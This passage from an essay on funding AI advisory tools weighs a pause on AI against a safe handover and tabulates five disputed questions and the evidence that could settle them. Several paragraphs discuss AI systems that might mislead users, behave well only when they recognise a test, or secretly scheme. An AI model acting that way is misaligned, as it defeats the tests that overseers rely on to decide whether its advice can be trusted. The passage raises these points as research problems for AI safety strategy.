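The essay argues that AI philosophers are unlikely to rescue the situation, because AI will probably be worse at philosophy than at AI research, so an intelligence explosion would come first. It adds that a correct answer might change nothing, since factory farming continues even though moral philosophers nearly agree that it is wrong.

It concludes, with serious doubts, that pausing AI is the best option. A pause may be unachievable, and most people care little about problems such as AI welfare, so they might not use the extra time to solve them. An aligned superintelligence might even do better than people would. One commenter replied that if people could solve these problems, human-level AI could too, and that very powerful systems would almost by definition be better at philosophy than people are today. But the reply doesn't address the order in which the abilities arrive,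 a concern the commenter partly shares.

In 2023, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) adopted new objectives, the first of which was to make major governments more likely to agree to halt progress towards AI smarter than humans. Someone with that aim could still value advisory tools that helped governments reach or verify an agreement. Tools for the long-run questions would matter much less to them until the halt was in place.

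### Which disagreements evidence could settle

Most of these disputes come from five underlying questions, each of which affects different parts of the priority formula:

| Question | Inputs it changes most | Useful evidence | Could it settle the question? |
|---|---|---|---|
| How fast will AI progress? | s, the share of decisions in the months gained | Repeated measurements of how much AI research AI does | Yes, but perhaps only shortly before the decisions |
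| Can people trust AI near human level? | D and g, harm and recognisably good advice | Tests in which a model could gain by misleading its users | In part |
| Do errors or incentives cause catastrophes? | m, the share due to misjudgement | How rivals act on a warning that they all believe | In part |
| Does skill carry over to questions nobody can check? | g for macrostrategy and moral philosophy | Tests on questions whose answers the testers hide | More for strategy than for ethics |
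| Is the goal survival or a good long-run future? | R, the amount at stake | Evidence on which mistakes become permanent | Only the factual part |

Proponents could agree on when an automated AI researcher will arrive and still disagree about what to fund, because they differ about what anyone can finish before then. 80,000 Hours thinks rapid progress makes decision tools more urgent, because people may have to make choices in months that once took years. *We won't solve post-alignment problems by doing research* treats short timelines as a reason to give up on direct research and seek a pause. Redwood plans how to hand over safely in a hurry.

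Developers learn something definite about a model's trustworthiness if it misleads users in a realistic test, but a model that behaves well may have recognised the test. Redwood explicitly sets aside both this problem and the problem of AI systems that secretly scheme, and assumes that someone else deals with them. Dai's proposal also depends on solving them, so a reliable test for scheming would do more to settle the argument about strategic competence than any measurement of strategic skill.

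Errors and incentives are hard to separate because incentives also cause errors. *AI for epistemics* warns of "a catastrophe we stumble into unawares", but a company that would lose customers by slowing down has a motive not to look for the danger. Finnveden acknowledges that political and self-serving motives distort people's beliefs. These distortions increase the share of risk due to misjudgement, but they also make people less likely to accept a correction.

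A natural experiment would help, in which several companies receive the same credible warning twice, first when each is free to ignore it and later when a rule binds them all. If they slow down only under the rule, advice to a single company is probably worth little, and a funder should favour tools for the people who write rules. If they slow down both times, Finnveden's view looks more plausible. But there will be few such cases, and companies may slow down the second time partly because the models have become more frightening rather than because of the rule.

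The carry-over question affects strategy and ethics differently, because only strategic advice includes predictions that researchers can eventually check. Bentham's Bulldog raises another difficulty for moral philosophy, that an AI that has never felt pain might not be able to see why pain is bad. He replies that models learn human intuitions from human writing, and that developers could build conscious AI if necessary. No test can yet show whether an AI is conscious, and building minds that can suffer in order to study suffering would itself raise a moral question.

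Evidence can narrow the disagreement about goals without ending it. Historians could study how often institutions have kept a moral mistake in place for centuries, and AI researchers could measure whether values persist when one model trains the next. If mistakes turned out to be easy to reverse, people who care about the long run would have less reason to hurry with moral philosophy. But some people care little about anything beyond the survival of those now alive, and they would have little reason to fund an AI philosopher for the sake of the distant future, even if it passed every test.
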